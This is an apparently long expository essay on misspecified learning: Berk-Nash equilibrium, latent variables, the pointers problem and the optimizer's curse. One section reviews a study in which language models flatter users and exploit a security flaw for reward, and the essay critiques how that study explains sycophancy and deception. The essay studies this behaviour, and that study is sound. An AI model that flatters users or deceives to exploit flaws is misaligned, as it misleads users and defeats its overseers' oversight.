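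Let $M^*(\sigma)$ be the set of hypotheses in $M$ that minimize $K(\sigma, \nu)$. The mixture $\sigma$ is a Berk-Nash equilibrium if there is a belief $b$ that puts all its probability on $M^*(\sigma)$ and under which every action with $\sigma(a) > 0$ maximizes expected utility:

$$\mathbb{E}_b(u \mid a) = \sum_\nu b(\nu) \sum_y \nu(y \mid a)\, u(a, y)$$

The full definition also covers several players and the information they receive before acting. If it required correct predictions instead of the closest hypotheses, it would be the definition of Nash equilibrium.

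An action that the agent never takes has weight zero in $K$, so only the model, not the data, limits what the agent may believe about that action. In the haunted house, the agent's model means it must conclude from the success of smoke that hymns work on 40 percent of nights.

An older concept, self-confirming equilibrium, requires beliefs to match exactly what the agent observes after the actions it takes. *Self-Confirming Equilibrium under Model Misspecification* (2026) points out that Berk-Nash equilibrium requires only that beliefs minimize the divergence, even if the minimum is above zero. The incense habit meets both requirements. Burning incense on exactly 80 percent of evenings is a Berk-Nash equilibrium but not a self-confirming one. At that rate $t$ is 0.5, so the agent is indifferent between the two practices, but neither works on half the nights, so its beliefs don't match what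 it observes. This equilibrium is fragile, because burning incense slightly more often raises $t$ above 0.5 and moves the agent towards using incense alone.

Esponda and Pouzo prove that with finitely many actions and outcomes, and some conditions on the hypotheses, at least one Berk-Nash equilibrium exists if the agent may randomize among actions. They also prove that if behavior converges, it converges to such an equilibrium. The converse fails, because there are equilibria that an optimizing agent need not reach from any reasonable prior. They prove a partial converse for agents that consider only the current round's payoff and make mistakes that die out over time.

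Fudenberg, Lanzani and Strack (2020) show that only "uniform" equilibria can be long-run outcomes. Several hypotheses may tie for closest to the truth, and an equilibrium is uniform, roughly, if its action is optimal whichever of them the agent believes. If the action is also strictly better than every alternative under all such beliefs, suitable initial beliefs can make the probability that the agent ends up there as close to one as you like. Both habits in the haunted house meet this stricter condition, so an agent can settle into either.

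Behavior doesn't always converge. Esponda and Pouzo (2025), in *Berk-Nash Rationalizability*, cover the remaining cases with a weaker concept. For a set of actions $A$, let $\Gamma(A)$ contain every action that is optimal under some belief over the closest hypotheses for some mixture of actions in $A$:

$$\Gamma(A) = \bigcup_{\sigma \in \Delta(A)}\; \bigcup_{b \in \Delta(M^*(\sigma))} \arg\max_a\, \mathbb{E}_b(u \mid a)$$

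Here $\Delta$ stands for the set of all probability distributions over a set. A set of actions $A$ is self-justifying if $A \subseteq \Gamma(A)$, and an action is Berk-Nash rationalizable if it belongs to such a set. Under standard continuity conditions, the rationalizable actions are those that remain when $\Gamma$ is applied repeatedly, starting from the set of all actions available to the agent. Esponda and Pouzo show that with probability one, every action that the agent takes or approaches infinitely often is rationalizable, whether or not its behavior converges.

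Rationalizability is most useful when few actions survive. In the haunted house with rates of 0.6 and 0.9, both actions survive, so the theorem rules nothing out. If smoke worked on only 40 percent of nights, $t$ would be below 0.5 for every $w$, so smoke would drop out in the first round and the agent would be sure to end up singing.

### Cycles

Now suppose smoke works on 40 percent of nights and hymns on 30 percent. An agent that always burns incense arrives at $t = 0.4$, infers that hymns work on 60 percent of nights, and switches to hymns. An agent that always sings arrives at $t = 0.7$, infers that smoke works on 70 percent of nights, and switches back to incense. Each practice looks worse than the alternative while the agent follows it, because under the model every failure of one is evidence for the other.

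The only equilibrium is a mixture with $w = 2/3$, the solution to $0.4w + 0.7(1-w) = 0.5$. This mixture matters even if the agent never deliberately mixes. *Asymptotic Behavior of Bayesian Learners with Misspecified Models* shows that if all the closest hypotheses agree about the actions the agent takes, and the frequency of those actions converges, then that frequency converges to a Berk-Nash equilibrium, even if the agent keeps switching between actions.

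An agent that starts with a uniform prior and burns incense when its estimate is exactly 0.5 keeps alternating between the two practices, in runs that average five evenings for incense and two and a half for hymns. It becomes more and more certain that $t$ is 0.5 and that both practices work half the time, but on average it gets a quiet night only 36.7 percent of the time. Always burning incense would have given it 40 percent.

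The economist Yaw Nyarko described a monopolist with this problem in 1991, and Esponda and Pouzo work out a numerical version. The monopolist can charge 2 or 10, and sells an average of 34 units at the low price and 2 at the high one. The low price is better because it brings in 68 on average instead of 20. The monopolist believes that average sales follow a straight line $a - bx$, where $x$ is the price, $a$ is between 33 and 40, and $b$ is between 3 and 3.5. The line through both true points has $a = 42$ and $b = 4$, both outside those ranges.

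If the monopolist charges 2, only the line with $a = 40$ and $b = 3$ fits its sales. This line predicts sales of 10 and revenue of 100 at the high price, so the monopolist raises the price. It then sells only 2 units, for revenue of 20. Every line in its model that fits these sales predicts sales of at least 26 and revenue of at least 52 at the low price, so it lowers the price again.

In the only equilibrium, the monopolist charges 2 with probability 35/36 and 10 with probability 1/36. It believes that $a = 40$ and $b = 10/3$, which makes the two prices look equally profitable. It expects average sales of 33.3 units at the low price and 6.7 at the high price, and both figures are wrong.

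Jin shows that cycles can also persist in a correctly specified model where several explanations fit the data equally well, but only for a set of true parameter values that has zero prior probability.

### Learning that makes choices worse

An overconfident learner would do better to ignore his data, whereas the agents above would have gained from ignoring theirs only by luck. Heidhues, Kőszegi and Strack (2018) studied someone who is certain of an inflated estimate of his own ability. When his results fall short of what he expects, he concludes that his circumstances are worse than they really are and adapts his actions to that belief. This makes his results worse, which he again blames on his circumstances.

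In an invented example of this mechanism, a manager's average output equals her skill plus the state of the market, minus half the gap between the market she planned for and the real one. Her skill and the market are both 10, but she is certain that her skill is 12. She correctly believes at first that the market is 10, plans for that, and produces 20 instead of the 22 she expected. Since she never doubts her skill, she concludes that the market must be 8.67, the value at which someone with a skill of 12 and her plan would produce 20. She then plans for 8.67, which lowers her output to 19.33. This is again less than she expected, so she lowers her estimate to 7.78.

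If she keeps refitting her estimate to the results of her latest plan, it approaches 6. At that estimate she expects 18 and gets 18, so nothing in her data suggests a mistake. Yet her belief about the market, which was correct at the start, is now wrong by 4, twice her original error about her skill, and every round of learning has lowered her output. *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) classes later work by Heidhues, Kőszegi and Strack, along with Nyarko's, as studies of learning from data that depend on the agent's actions. It reports that the stable outcomes of many such processes are Berk-Nash equilibria or a subset of them.

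Learning can also make choices worse when the agent has plenty of data on every action. In another of Esponda and Pouzo's examples, based on a story from Tversky and Kahneman, an instructor watches a student perform, praises or criticizes the student, and then watches a second performance. Both performances are independent draws from a standard normal distribution, so her comments have no effect. She believes the second performance equals the first plus the effect of her comment. She also dislikes lying, so criticizing a good performance or praising a bad one lowers her payoff in proportion to how good or bad it was.

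Suppose she begins honestly, praising above-average performances and criticizing the rest. Criticized students then improve by 0.80 on average and praised students get worse by 0.80, only because extreme performances tend to be followed by ordinary ones. She concludes that criticism is better than praise by 1.60. If the penalty for lying is 1.81 per unit, she starts to criticize everyone below 0.88. Now she praises only very good performances, which are followed by larger drops, so criticism looks even better. She ends up criticizing everyone below 1, or 84 percent of students. She tries both comments all the time, but this doesn't help her because she has no hypothesis in which students drift back to the average by themselves.

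A false model doesn't always lead to a bad choice. Esponda and Pouzo consider a worker who chooses how hard to work under a progressive tax. If she believes that the tax is a fixed percentage of income, the closest hypothesis sets that percentage at her average tax rate. This is lower than the rate on her last dollar, so she works too much. If she instead believes that tax rises with income along a straight line that need not start at zero, the closest hypothesis has the correct average slope around her income. She then works the right amount, although she is wrong about the tax on other incomes. Her choice depends only on the slope near her income, which she can learn from her own data.

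### Thompson sampling

Dai (2025), in *Dynamic Decision-Making under Model Misspecification*, studies Thompson sampling when none of finitely many hypotheses is true. In Thompson sampling, the agent acts on a hypothesis drawn at random from its posterior. Dai assumes a "pseudo-truth set" such that, for every hypothesis outside the set, some member of the set fits better by a fixed margin whatever the agent does. The expected posterior probability outside the set after $t$ rounds is then at most $\alpha e^{-\beta t}$ for some positive constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$, so the agent's choice of actions can't stop the posterior from concentrating on the set.

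There is no such guarantee inside the set. A hypothesis can come to dominate the posterior only if it fits the data from the action that would be best if it were true at least as well as its rivals do. This is close to the condition for a Berk-Nash equilibrium. Separate runs may settle on different hypotheses, and within one run the posterior may keep shifting among several.

The haunted house gives examples of both. When the rates are 0.6 and 0.9, an agent that has come to believe that $t = 0.6$ draws values below 0.5 more and more rarely, so it gradually stops exploring and stays with smoke. It keeps switching if the rates are 0.4 and 0.3.

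In Dai's simulations, the agent assumes that reward is a quadratic function of its action. In one simulation, this is true except in a narrow band around the peak, where rewards are lower than a quadratic would give. The parameters the agent considered most probable never settled on a single value. Its average regret, the reward it loses per round compared with an agent that knows the truth, leveled off above zero. Dai describes the loss as fairly modest compared with the case where reward is quadratic everywhere.

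The evidence for a lasting loss comes from the simulations. Dai's corollary only gives a constant upper bound on average regret. Any method has such a bound when rewards have a bounded range, so the corollary doesn't show that regret stays above zero.

### A test on language models

Xu, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Traps*, use this theory to explain why language models flatter users, make things up and deceive, even after training meant to prevent it. Their model of flattery is the same as the one with smoke and hymns. S now means agreeing with a user who is wrong, H means correcting the user, and success is approval from a human rater or from a model trained to imitate one. The agent assumes that the approval rates add up to 1. The predictions depend on which rates are above 0.5:

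| True approval rates | Agent that assumes they add up to 1 | Agent that knows both rates |
|---|---|---|
| Agreeing above 0.5, correcting below | Agrees | Agrees |
| Correcting above 0.5, agreeing below | Corrects | Corrects |
| Both above 0.5 | Settles on either, depending on its history | Does whichever earns more approval |
| Both below 0.5 | Keeps switching | Does whichever earns more approval |

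Xu and colleagues conclude that honesty has to receive approval more than half the time and flattery less than half the time, and that rewarding honesty more than flattery is not enough.

The borders are at 0.5 because the agent assumes that the rates add up to 1. If it assumed that they added up to 1.4, the borders would be at 0.7. With true rates of 0.6 for agreeing and 0.9 for correcting, it would infer from the 0.6 that correcting has a rate of 0.8, switch to correcting, and keep doing it. Xu and colleagues call their version simple but representative. They don't derive it from anything known about how a language model represents approval. They use the same formulas to explain made-up answers, with fluency in place of agreement and truth in place of correction.

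A different model covers more serious deception. The agent chooses between a safe honest action and a deceptive one that benefits it unless it gets caught. The agent can consider only a limited range of probabilities of being caught. If the true probability lies outside this range, the agent settles on the nearest value in the range. An agent that can't consider a risk above 10 percent will therefore go on deceiving even if it gets caught 80 percent of the time.

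The experiments tested these predictions on six language models in more than 30,000 trials and 1.5 million interactions: Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, Qwen3-235B-A22B, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o mini and GPT-5 Nano. The models received no further training, and each learned only from a record of its last ten steps in its prompt.

In the flattery experiment, a user stated a false belief, such as that the earth is flat, and the model chose whether to agree or correct the user. It then received a score of 0 or 1, drawn at random with a success rate that depended on its choice. The prompt told it to maximize this score and to check the record for what actually earned it. Xu and colleagues tested a 10 by 10 grid of success rates for agreeing and correcting, with ten runs of 50 steps for each pair of rates. They measured how often the model agreed in the last fifth of each run and how often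 it switched.

The results match the table. When correcting had the high rate and agreeing the low one, the median rate of agreement was near zero for all six models. When the rates were reversed, the models agreed nearly all the time. Results varied widely when both rates were high, and the models switched most often when both were low.

The observed behavior also fits simpler explanations. A model that stays with whatever works more than half the time, and otherwise tries the alternative, would match the table's predictions without any belief about how the two rates are related. A learner with a correct model but a short memory could also behave this way. After ten steps of agreeing, its record contains nothing about correcting, so it may never find out that correcting works better. Xu and colleagues say that their results rule out standard equilibrium models. The results are evidence against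 an agent that already knows both rates, but not against a learner that has a correct model and explores too little. The wide variation when both rates are high is also only weak evidence of two stable habits, because the plots pool many different pairs of rates. Runs with identical rates that ended in opposite habits would be clearer evidence.

Xu and colleagues measured only the models' choices, but the assumption that the two success rates add up to 1 could be tested more directly. One test would show a model a record in which agreeing succeeds 60 percent of the time and ask how often correcting would succeed. Another would make the model correct the user on one step in ten, with agreeing succeeding 60 percent of the time and correcting 90 percent. A learner that holds the assumption would go back to agreeing, while one that estimates the rates separately would switch to correcting once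 it had enough data.

In the deception experiment, the model could report a security flaw for 10 points or exploit it, which earned 100 points if nobody caught it and cost 100 if somebody did. Exploiting is the better choice if the probability of getting caught is below 0.45. Xu and colleagues varied this probability from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, again with ten runs of 50 steps. They gave the models three kinds of prompt:

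- The overconfident prompt put the risk below 10 percent and added that "you rarely update this belief, even after failures". The models exploited the flaw nearly every time, even when they were certain to get caught.
- The pessimistic prompt put the risk above 90 percent and called safety the highest priority. The models almost never exploited the flaw, even when there was no risk at all.
- The third prompt told the models to estimate the risk from the record but to keep the estimate between 10 and 60 percent. They exploited the flaw less often as the risk rose, but often didn't stop completely above 0.45.

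Xu and colleagues take this as confirmation that an agent's prior beliefs decide whether it is safe, whatever the real risk. But the first two prompts dictate the belief, and the overconfident one also tells the model to disregard evidence, so a model that simply follows instructions would produce the same results. The third prompt allows learning, but the model's memory is so short that after ten honest steps the prompt contains no record of getting caught. The model may then try the exploit again because it has lost evidence that a Bayesian agent would remember.

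They recommend building agents that cannot form the optimistic beliefs that would justify deception. But the pessimistic agent in their experiment is also misspecified. When there is no risk of getting caught, it misjudges that risk as badly as the overconfident agent does when getting caught is certain, and it gives up 90 points a step. Its error is safe only because the designers knew in advance which action they wanted to prevent and which false belief would prevent it.

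The experiments therefore show how six models behave over 50 steps when a prompt gives them a goal, a short record and, in some cases, a fixed belief. Xu and colleagues justify using prompts by citing research that treats learning within a prompt as a form of Bayesian inference. Their explanation of flattery, however, concerns training, where feedback changes a model's weights and the changed model then produces the next batch of data. Testing that explanation would require training models on feedback to their own answers, with some starting with a habit of agreeing and others with a habit of correcting. The test would then check whether these habits persist at approval rates such as 0.6 and 0.9, even when the models regularly have to try both agreeing and correcting.

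## Goals about things the agent cannot observe

The agent that burned incense or sang hymns wanted quiet nights, and it could count them. Even when its model was wrong, its records showed how well each practice worked. An agent that wants the ghost to be content cannot record whether it succeeds. It can only infer the ghost's mood from the knocking, and what it infers depends on its model.

### How data constrain a latent variable

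A hypothesis with a latent variable $z$ gives a joint probability to $z$ and the observations $o$. Since the agent sees only $o$, Bayes' rule uses the sum over all values of $z$:

$$\nu(o) = \sum_z \nu(o, z)$$

If two hypotheses have the same sum for every $o$, no data can change the odds between them. Suppose the agent also considers the hypothesis that contentment makes ghosts knock more, so that a content ghost knocks on 70 percent of nights and a discontented one on 10 percent. This hypothesis swaps the moods in the original one and makes the same predictions about knocking. The agent can become certain that its ghost is the noisy kind, but its odds on whether noisy ghosts are the content ones will not change.

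Steinhardt, in *Latent Variables and Model Mis-Specification*, describes how people use such models to learn about something they can't observe. Let $x$ be the known circumstances of a case, $y$ the observed outcome, and $z$ the latent variable that connects them. The procedure has two steps:

1. Find the parameters $\hat\theta$ that best predict the outcomes, by maximizing $\sum_i \ln \sum_z p_\theta(y_i, z \mid x_i)$.
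2. Keep those parameters and infer the latent variable from them, using $p_{\hat\theta}(z \mid x_i, y_i)$ for the cases in the data and $p_{\hat\theta}(z \mid x)$ for a new case whose outcome is unknown.

If the model is correct, this gives the right distribution over $z$ in the long run. If the model is wrong, the first step finds the hypothesis closest to the truth about $y$, and the second step uses that hypothesis to infer $z$, although the first step tested it only on $y$.

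In Steinhardt's example, $y$ is the drink that a consumer buys, $x$ includes the price and other attributes of the drinks, and $z$ is her utility for each drink. She prefers cold drinks on warm days, but the data don't include the temperature. This omission can distort the inferred utilities. If something in the data varies with the temperature, the fitted model may attribute her preference for cold drinks to it. The model may also make her utilities more uncertain, or move them closer together so that chance has more influence on her choice.

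An extreme case shows the last effect. Suppose a consumer always buys lemonade on warm days and tea on cold ones, and half the days are warm. A model that omits temperature can at best give lemonade a 50% chance each day, so it assigns the two drinks equal utility, but she strongly prefers one of them every day. The model's sales forecasts are right on average, but a shop that relied on its utilities would expect her to be as happy with lemonade as with tea on a cold day.

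Steinhardt points out that calling $z$ "the utility function" does not make it one. Renaming it "thirst" would leave every probability unchanged. The consumer's preferences may not have the form of a utility function, and the inferred $z$ matches what she wants only if the model is also right about how her wants lead to purchases. Steinhardt's more serious example is the design of timber auctions, where the seller has to know what bidders want to predict how they would bid under different rules. He suggests judging a latent variable by its predictions across many counterfactual situations as well as the observed one.

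### Happiness and the light

A latent variable can be wrong even if the model fits perfectly. In an invented example, a camera takes three pictures of a person, and software marks each picture 1 if it detects a smile and 0 if it doesn't. The probability of a 1 depends on the person's mood and on the light in the room:

| | Happy | Unhappy |
|---|---|---|
| Lit | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Dark | 0.2 | 0.1 |

All four combinations are equally likely, and the three readings are independent once the combination is fixed. The agent wants the person to be happy. In its model, the readings depend on a single hidden cause with two values, labelled "happy" and "unhappy". The model does not include the light.

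The best fit makes the two values equally likely and gives a 1 with probability 0.854 for "happy" and 0.146 for "unhappy". It gives every pattern of three readings its true probability. That probability depends only on the averages of $p$, $p^2$ and $p^3$ over the hidden states, where $p$ is the probability of a 1 in a given state. These averages are 0.5, 0.375 and 0.3125 for both the four real states and the agent's two states. The divergence is therefore zero, and three readings per person cannot show that the model is wrong, however many people are included.

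After three 1s, the agent's probability that the person is happy is

$$\frac{0.854^3}{0.854^3 + 0.146^3} = 0.995$$

The correct figure is

$$\frac{0.9^3 + 0.2^3}{0.9^3 + 0.8^3 + 0.2^3 + 0.1^3} = 0.590$$

The probability that the light is on, however, is 0.993. The light changes the chance of a 1 by 0.7 and happiness by only 0.1, so a model with room for one cause ends up with something very close to the light. Extra readings make this worse. A single reading matches the person's mood 55 percent of the time and the light 85 percent, while the majority of three readings matches the mood 53.8 percent of the time and the light 93.4 percent.

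The agent's model makes a wrong prediction once there is a fourth reading, because the probability of four 1s is the average of $p^4$. The true probability is 0.2669, and the model gives 0.2656, a difference of about 0.1 percentage points. The agent has no better hypothesis to compare with its model, and even someone who had the true description would need four readings from each of about ten thousand people before the odds reached 50 to 1 in its favor.

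Now suppose the agent can use the light switch and learns its effects by trial. With the light on, 85 percent of readings are 1s, and with it off, 15 percent are. If the agent keeps its fitted rates, the share of happy people that best explains the readings is above 99 percent with the light on and below 1 percent with it off. It concludes that turning on the light makes people happy, although half of them are happy either way. An action that made every unhappy person happy without affecting the light would raise the agent's estimate only from about 45 to about 55 percent, so the agent would choose to turn on the light instead.

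One can describe such an agent without mentioning its latent variable. Averaging its utility over the hidden states, as in Hibbard's formula, gives each history a score, and an agent that maximizes the expected score makes the same choices. If "happy" has utility 1 and a prior probability of 0.5, the score is 0.995 after three 1s, 0.854 after two, 0.146 after one and 0.005 after none. Because the score rises with the number of 1s, the agent behaves like one that collects 1s, even though its goal is to make people happy.

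Defining the goal inside the model prevents the agent from tampering with its observations only if the model includes a way for the readings to rise without the goal being met. An agent that knows about the delusion box can tell that readings from the box are not evidence about its dogs. The light switch is also a delusion box for the agent with the camera, but that agent's model cannot describe it as one, because every hypothesis in the model attributes 1s to happiness.

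### The pointers problem

A designer could repair the camera agent by adding the light to its model, since the person really is either happy or unhappy. Wentworth (2020), in *The Pointers Problem*, argues that the difficulty goes deeper when the things an agent values are themselves defined by a model. His argument is about human values and has these premises:

1. People care about the state of the world, including parts they never see, such as the happiness of people they will never meet.
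2. Nobody can take in the whole world, so what people value depends on facts they will never know. Someone might pay to have their name etched on a plaque aboard a spacecraft that is leaving the solar system. They would mind if the engraver left the name off, but they might never find out.
3. More processing power would not be enough to establish these facts, because people also lack the data. A smiling face may hide misery.
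4. More detailed physical data would not be enough either, because people care about other people, trees and cars and have no direct interest in molecules.
5. People care about how things are and not just about their own estimates. Tricking someone into thinking that all is well does not make it well.
6. Some of the things people value may not exist.

Wentworth concludes from these premises that the inputs are latent variables in a person's world model, which the person treats as things in the world. The inputs can't be a complete physical description of the world, because people had values before anyone had heard of quantum fields. The fifth premise rules out people's own estimates. The pointers problem is to find out which features of the environment, or of another model, correspond to these variables, if any, and to explain what "correspond" means.

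Wentworth considers a Bayesian agent that maximizes expected utility using a causal model. Such an agent never needs to calculate its whole utility. If its utility is a sum of terms $f_i(X_i)$ and its action affects only $X_3$, it can compare its options by $f_3(X_3)$ alone. Its utility function can therefore depend on people it has never thought about. An observer also cannot recover the full utility function from the agent's behavior, because the agent's choices contain no information about how it values things those choices don't affect.

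Some latent variables, such as "tree", clearly have referents. Trees recur all over the Earth, and examining one gives information about others. An alien with a very different model could notice this pattern and use it to make predictions. Other latent variables, such as "ghost" and "perpetual motion machine", probably have no referent.

Steinhardt was concerned with errors in the model used by whoever does the inferring, such as the economist who studies drinks. Wentworth thinks the problem is worse, because the inputs to human values are latent variables in the human's model, which the designers of an AI system cannot choose. If the system uses the human's model, it will predict badly wherever the human is wrong. But if it uses its own model, even a perfectly accurate one, the variables that the human's values refer to may not be defined. For example, an accurate model of the haunted house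 would include the pipes but no ghost, so the goal of keeping the ghost content would not refer to anything in the model.

Wentworth also shows how easily a designer can take a solution for granted. In one example, an AI system learns what people want by showing them pictures of possible worlds and asking them to rank the worlds. People would rank a world lower if its news reports showed mass graves, but they might miss a massacre that went unreported. The system could conclude that people prefer massacres to go unreported. The natural explanation, that the system learned people's estimates instead of their real values, assumes that there is a real value for the estimates to differ from, and so that the latent variables refer to something.

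Even if two agents predict accurately and agree on every prediction, they can explain the observations with different latent variables. *Natural Latents* is about the conditions under which one agent can guarantee that its latent variables are functions of the other's.

### Whether a richer learner would find the right variable

A commenter on Steinhardt's essay objects that a capable learner would abandon a model that doesn't fit. Given data that follow a curve, a system like AIXI would consider shapes other than a straight line and soon favor the right one.

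This is a good answer to errors that show up in predictions. With enough readings per person, a learner that allowed for two hidden causes would eventually predict the camera readings better than the agent with one. But it would still need to know which of the two causes was happiness. Swapping the names "light" and "happiness" would change none of its predictions, however many readings it had. A learner that initially believed happiness was the main cause of smiles would call the light "happiness".

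Medical researchers have the same difficulty when they evaluate tests for a disease that no test detects with certainty. Like the camera agent, they often treat the disease as a hidden cause that is either present or absent, and assume that the test results are independent among people with the disease and among people without it. Okkaoglu, Welton and Jones (2024), in *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models*, simulated four tests, two of which were correlated among people with the disease. For each of 504 combinations of settings, they created 1,000 data sets of 500 to 5,000 people each and fitted the model that assumes independence.

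The model tended to overestimate the sensitivity of the correlated tests, which is the share of diseased people who test positive. The median error was 0.094, but in some cases it was around 0.4. The standard checks detected a poor overall fit in 65 to 74 percent of cases, but they identified the correlated pair of tests only 10 to 12 percent of the time and wrongly pointed to the other pair 50 to 65 percent of the time. They probably pointed to the wrong pair because the hidden variable moves towards whatever the correlated tests have in common, as it moved towards the light, and the unexplained correlation then appears between the other two tests.

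Richer models help if researchers know in advance which tests are correlated. In a follow-up simulation, Okkaoglu, Welton and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Class Log‐Linear Models for Estimating Diagnostic Test Accuracy*, found substantial improvements when they specified these correlations in the model. They also tried including every possible pairwise correlation, with priors that pull unnecessary ones towards zero. This worked reasonably well when the correlations existed only among the diseased or only among the healthy, but with more complex patterns the calculations often failed to converge. *Latent Class Analysis*, which discusses tests for the parasitic disease schistosomiasis, reports that different kinds of model give substantially different estimates of prevalence and accuracy. With ten tests or fewer, it is typically very difficult to tell statistically which of two forms of correlation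 is right.

A wrong latent variable can be better than none. *Estimating sensitivity and specificity of diagnostic tests using latent class models* (2023) finds that wrongly assuming independence is much better than treating one imperfect test as the truth. The same approach would fail for the camera, where three readings together track happiness slightly less well than one. The camera software responds mainly to the light, whereas a medical test is designed to respond mainly to the disease.

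Fitting the data well is not enough for large neural networks to escape the problem. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (2025) proves, for a class of such models, that two can be arbitrarily close to the best possible likelihood and have entirely dissimilar internal representations. Image classifiers trained for the paper also had dissimilar representations despite performing similarly well. *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity* (2026) constructs two models whose divergence is only about 0.002. They represent their inputs identically, but the vectors that represent their possible outputs are not similar even up to a linear transformation. The 2025 paper also gives the objection some support. It defines a stricter distance between distributions and proves that models close by that measure do have similar representations, up to a linear transformation.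 On synthetic data, wider networks were closer by this measure and had more similar representations.

### Whether the fault lies in the data

Adhyyan Narang, commenting on Steinhardt's essay, argues that wrong latent variables come from limited data more than from misspecification. There may be too little data, which is a problem even for a correct model, or there may be plenty of data that isn't rich enough to identify the latent variable. Narang thinks the second case arises only if the model is misspecified.

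It can also arise when the model is correct. With two yes-or-no tests, a model with one hidden two-valued cause has five parameters, but the data supply only three independent frequencies. In *Comparative diagnostic evaluation of real-time PCR and culture for detecting pathogens* (2025), a study of infected foot wounds, many different parameter values fitted the two tests essentially equally well, and the estimates depended on where the fitting procedure started. With three tests there are seven parameters and seven frequencies, which is why the camera agent could fit its readings exactly. It takes at least four tests to have frequencies left over for checking the assumption of independence, as *Accuracy of p53 Codon 72 Polymorphism Status Determined by Multiple Laboratory Methods* notes for its own genetic tests.

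Narang is right that the camera agent needs better data. Its model predicts three readings perfectly, and realizability compares only predictions, so the model isn't misspecified for those readings. But the model also determines whether the agent looks for better data and how the agent uses them. An agent with the correct model would be only 59 percent sure after three 1s and would have a reason to keep looking. Even in a room it knew was lit, each 1 would multiply the odds of happiness by just 9/8, and it would need about eighty readings of a happy person to become 95 percent sure. The agent with one hidden cause is already 99.5 percent sure after three. If someone gave it a light meter, it would treat the meter's readings as more evidence of happiness, and its "happy" would match the light even more closely.

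More data of the same kind don't help either. Steinhardt distinguishes misspecification from overfitting, in which a model fits noise because it has too little data. He imagines fitting a straight line to data that follow a parabola. If the curve is $y = x^2$ and the data are spread evenly between $x = 0$ and $x = 1$, the best line has a slope of 1. If they are spread evenly between 9 and 10, the best line has a slope of 19. More data from either range would make the estimate more precise, but a parabola has no single true slope to estimate.

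*The Pointers Problem: Clarifications/Variations* (Demski, 2021) likewise separates the problem of identifying someone's values from the problem of representing them in one's own model. An AI system might know exactly what a person believes and values but have no variable in its own model for the thing the person values, and more data about the person would not supply one.

### When the true utility is undefined

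Another objection is that if a latent variable refers to nothing real, there is no true utility for the agent to get wrong. Wentworth himself doubts that a true value always exists. One might then conclude that a goal about ghosts does no harm beyond wasting some resources.

A variable in a false model can still be meaningful. Newtonian mechanics is false, but its figure of 9.8 meters per second squared for gravity at the Earth's surface gives good predictions for falling stones and pendulums. Happiness in the camera example is also well defined, although the agent's model is wrong about it. In such cases, the agent can simply fail to get what it wants.

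Depression is harder to classify because people talk about it as a single hidden condition that causes various symptoms, but, as Demski notes, many psychologists think it is a set of symptoms that reinforce one another. A latent variable is useful if it makes a model shorter or faster without making its predictions worse. An agent that treats the variable as real also assumes an extra fact, one that could in principle have been different while everything else stayed the same. An agent may invent the variable for convenience and then come to value one of its states.

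Fitting the usual statistical model does not reveal whether a hidden factor has effects of its own or only summarizes the measurements. Imai (2021), in *Causal Inference with Latent Variables*, a commentary on work by VanderWeele and Vansteelandt, explains that researchers often estimate a hidden factor such as depression or well-being and then treat it as a cause. VanderWeele and Vansteelandt derive a statistical test of this causal reading, so data can sometimes provide evidence against it.

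For someone who wants to eliminate depression, it may not matter much which account of it is correct, since a treatment that removed all the symptoms would presumably satisfy them either way. Someone who values honesty and diligence because they believe their ancestors' ghosts are watching has less to fall back on if the ghosts do not exist. A commenter on Demski's essay is not very concerned about such cases, because few of a person's values depend on any one variable and the rest would stay the same. Demski's hard case is a believer who would not trust their own reaction to losing the belief. They might keep valuing honesty without the ghosts, give it up, or try to work out which of their values they would have held anyway, and their existing utility function does not determine which.

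Vanessa Kosoy, in a review of Wentworth's essay, suggests that the puzzle partly comes from treating the person's model as fixed. People learn, so she thinks the model is better treated as a prior over many hypotheses, some of which may be much closer to the truth than the one the person currently believes. A goal can then survive the discovery that the model it was stated in is wrong. But this works only if the utility function applies to every hypothesis in the prior, and Kosoy notes that someone still has to explain how to define such a function.

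## What the agent does in situations its model does not cover

The agent's model can fail to cover the plumber's offer to replace the pipes in three ways, each of which distorts the agent's choice differently. The agent's hypotheses may predict what will happen by extending patterns from ordinary nights to a situation that is nothing like them. Some hypotheses may describe a house without a ghost, in which the agent's goal has nothing to refer to. Others may make no prediction about what happens once the wall is open.

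### Choosing what the model overestimates

Suppose an agent chooses among 100 options, all worth 0. Its estimate of each option's value contains an independent error with a standard normal distribution, so it is as likely to guess too low as too high. The agent takes the option with the highest estimate. The largest of 100 such errors is about 2.5 on average, so the agent expects about 2.5 and gets 0. With 10 options it would expect about 1.5, and with a million about 4.9. Searching more options here makes the agent's expectation more wrong without improving the outcome.

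The decision analysts James Smith and Robert Winkler named this effect the optimizer's curse in 2006. It doesn't require the options to be equally good. Let $i$ be the option that the agent chooses and $b$ the one that is really best, with true values $v$ and estimates $\hat v$. The chosen option has at least as high an estimate as $b$ and at most as high a true value, so

$$\hat v_i - v_i \;\ge\; \hat v_b - v_b$$

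The errors don't affect which option is really best, so if the estimates are unbiased, the agent's overestimate of the best option is zero on average. Its overestimate of the option it chooses is at least as large, and is therefore zero or more on average.

A Bayesian agent with a correct model avoids the optimizer's curse by moving each estimate towards the value it expects of a typical option. If the true values and the errors both had standard normal distributions, it would halve every estimate. The highest of 100 raw estimates would be about 3.5 on average, and the agent would correctly expect that option to be worth about 1.8. But it can make this correction only if it knows how large its errors are. An agent with a misspecified model allows only for uncertainty among its hypotheses, not for errors that all of them share.

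The curse does more damage when some estimates are less reliable than others, because maximization favors the options with the largest errors. Suppose the agent knows that a familiar option is worth exactly 2, and it also has 100 unfamiliar options that are worth 0 but whose estimates have the same errors as before. It chooses an unfamiliar option 90 percent of the time. Even if the familiar option is worth 3, it still chooses an unfamiliar one 13 percent of the time.

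Errors outside the range of the data are usually systematic, which can be worse. Suppose that burning $x$ sticks of incense gives the house a comfort score of $10x - x^2$, because a little smoke smells pleasant and a lot makes people cough. The agent has tried amounts spread evenly between zero and two sticks, and its model can only fit straight lines. The best fit is $8x + 0.67$, which is never wrong by more than 0.67 within that range. If the agent has a box of 20 sticks, it burns them all, expecting a score of about 161 and getting −200. The model's small errors up to two sticks did not limit its error at 20. The agent discovers its mistake because comfort, unlike the ghost's mood, is observable.

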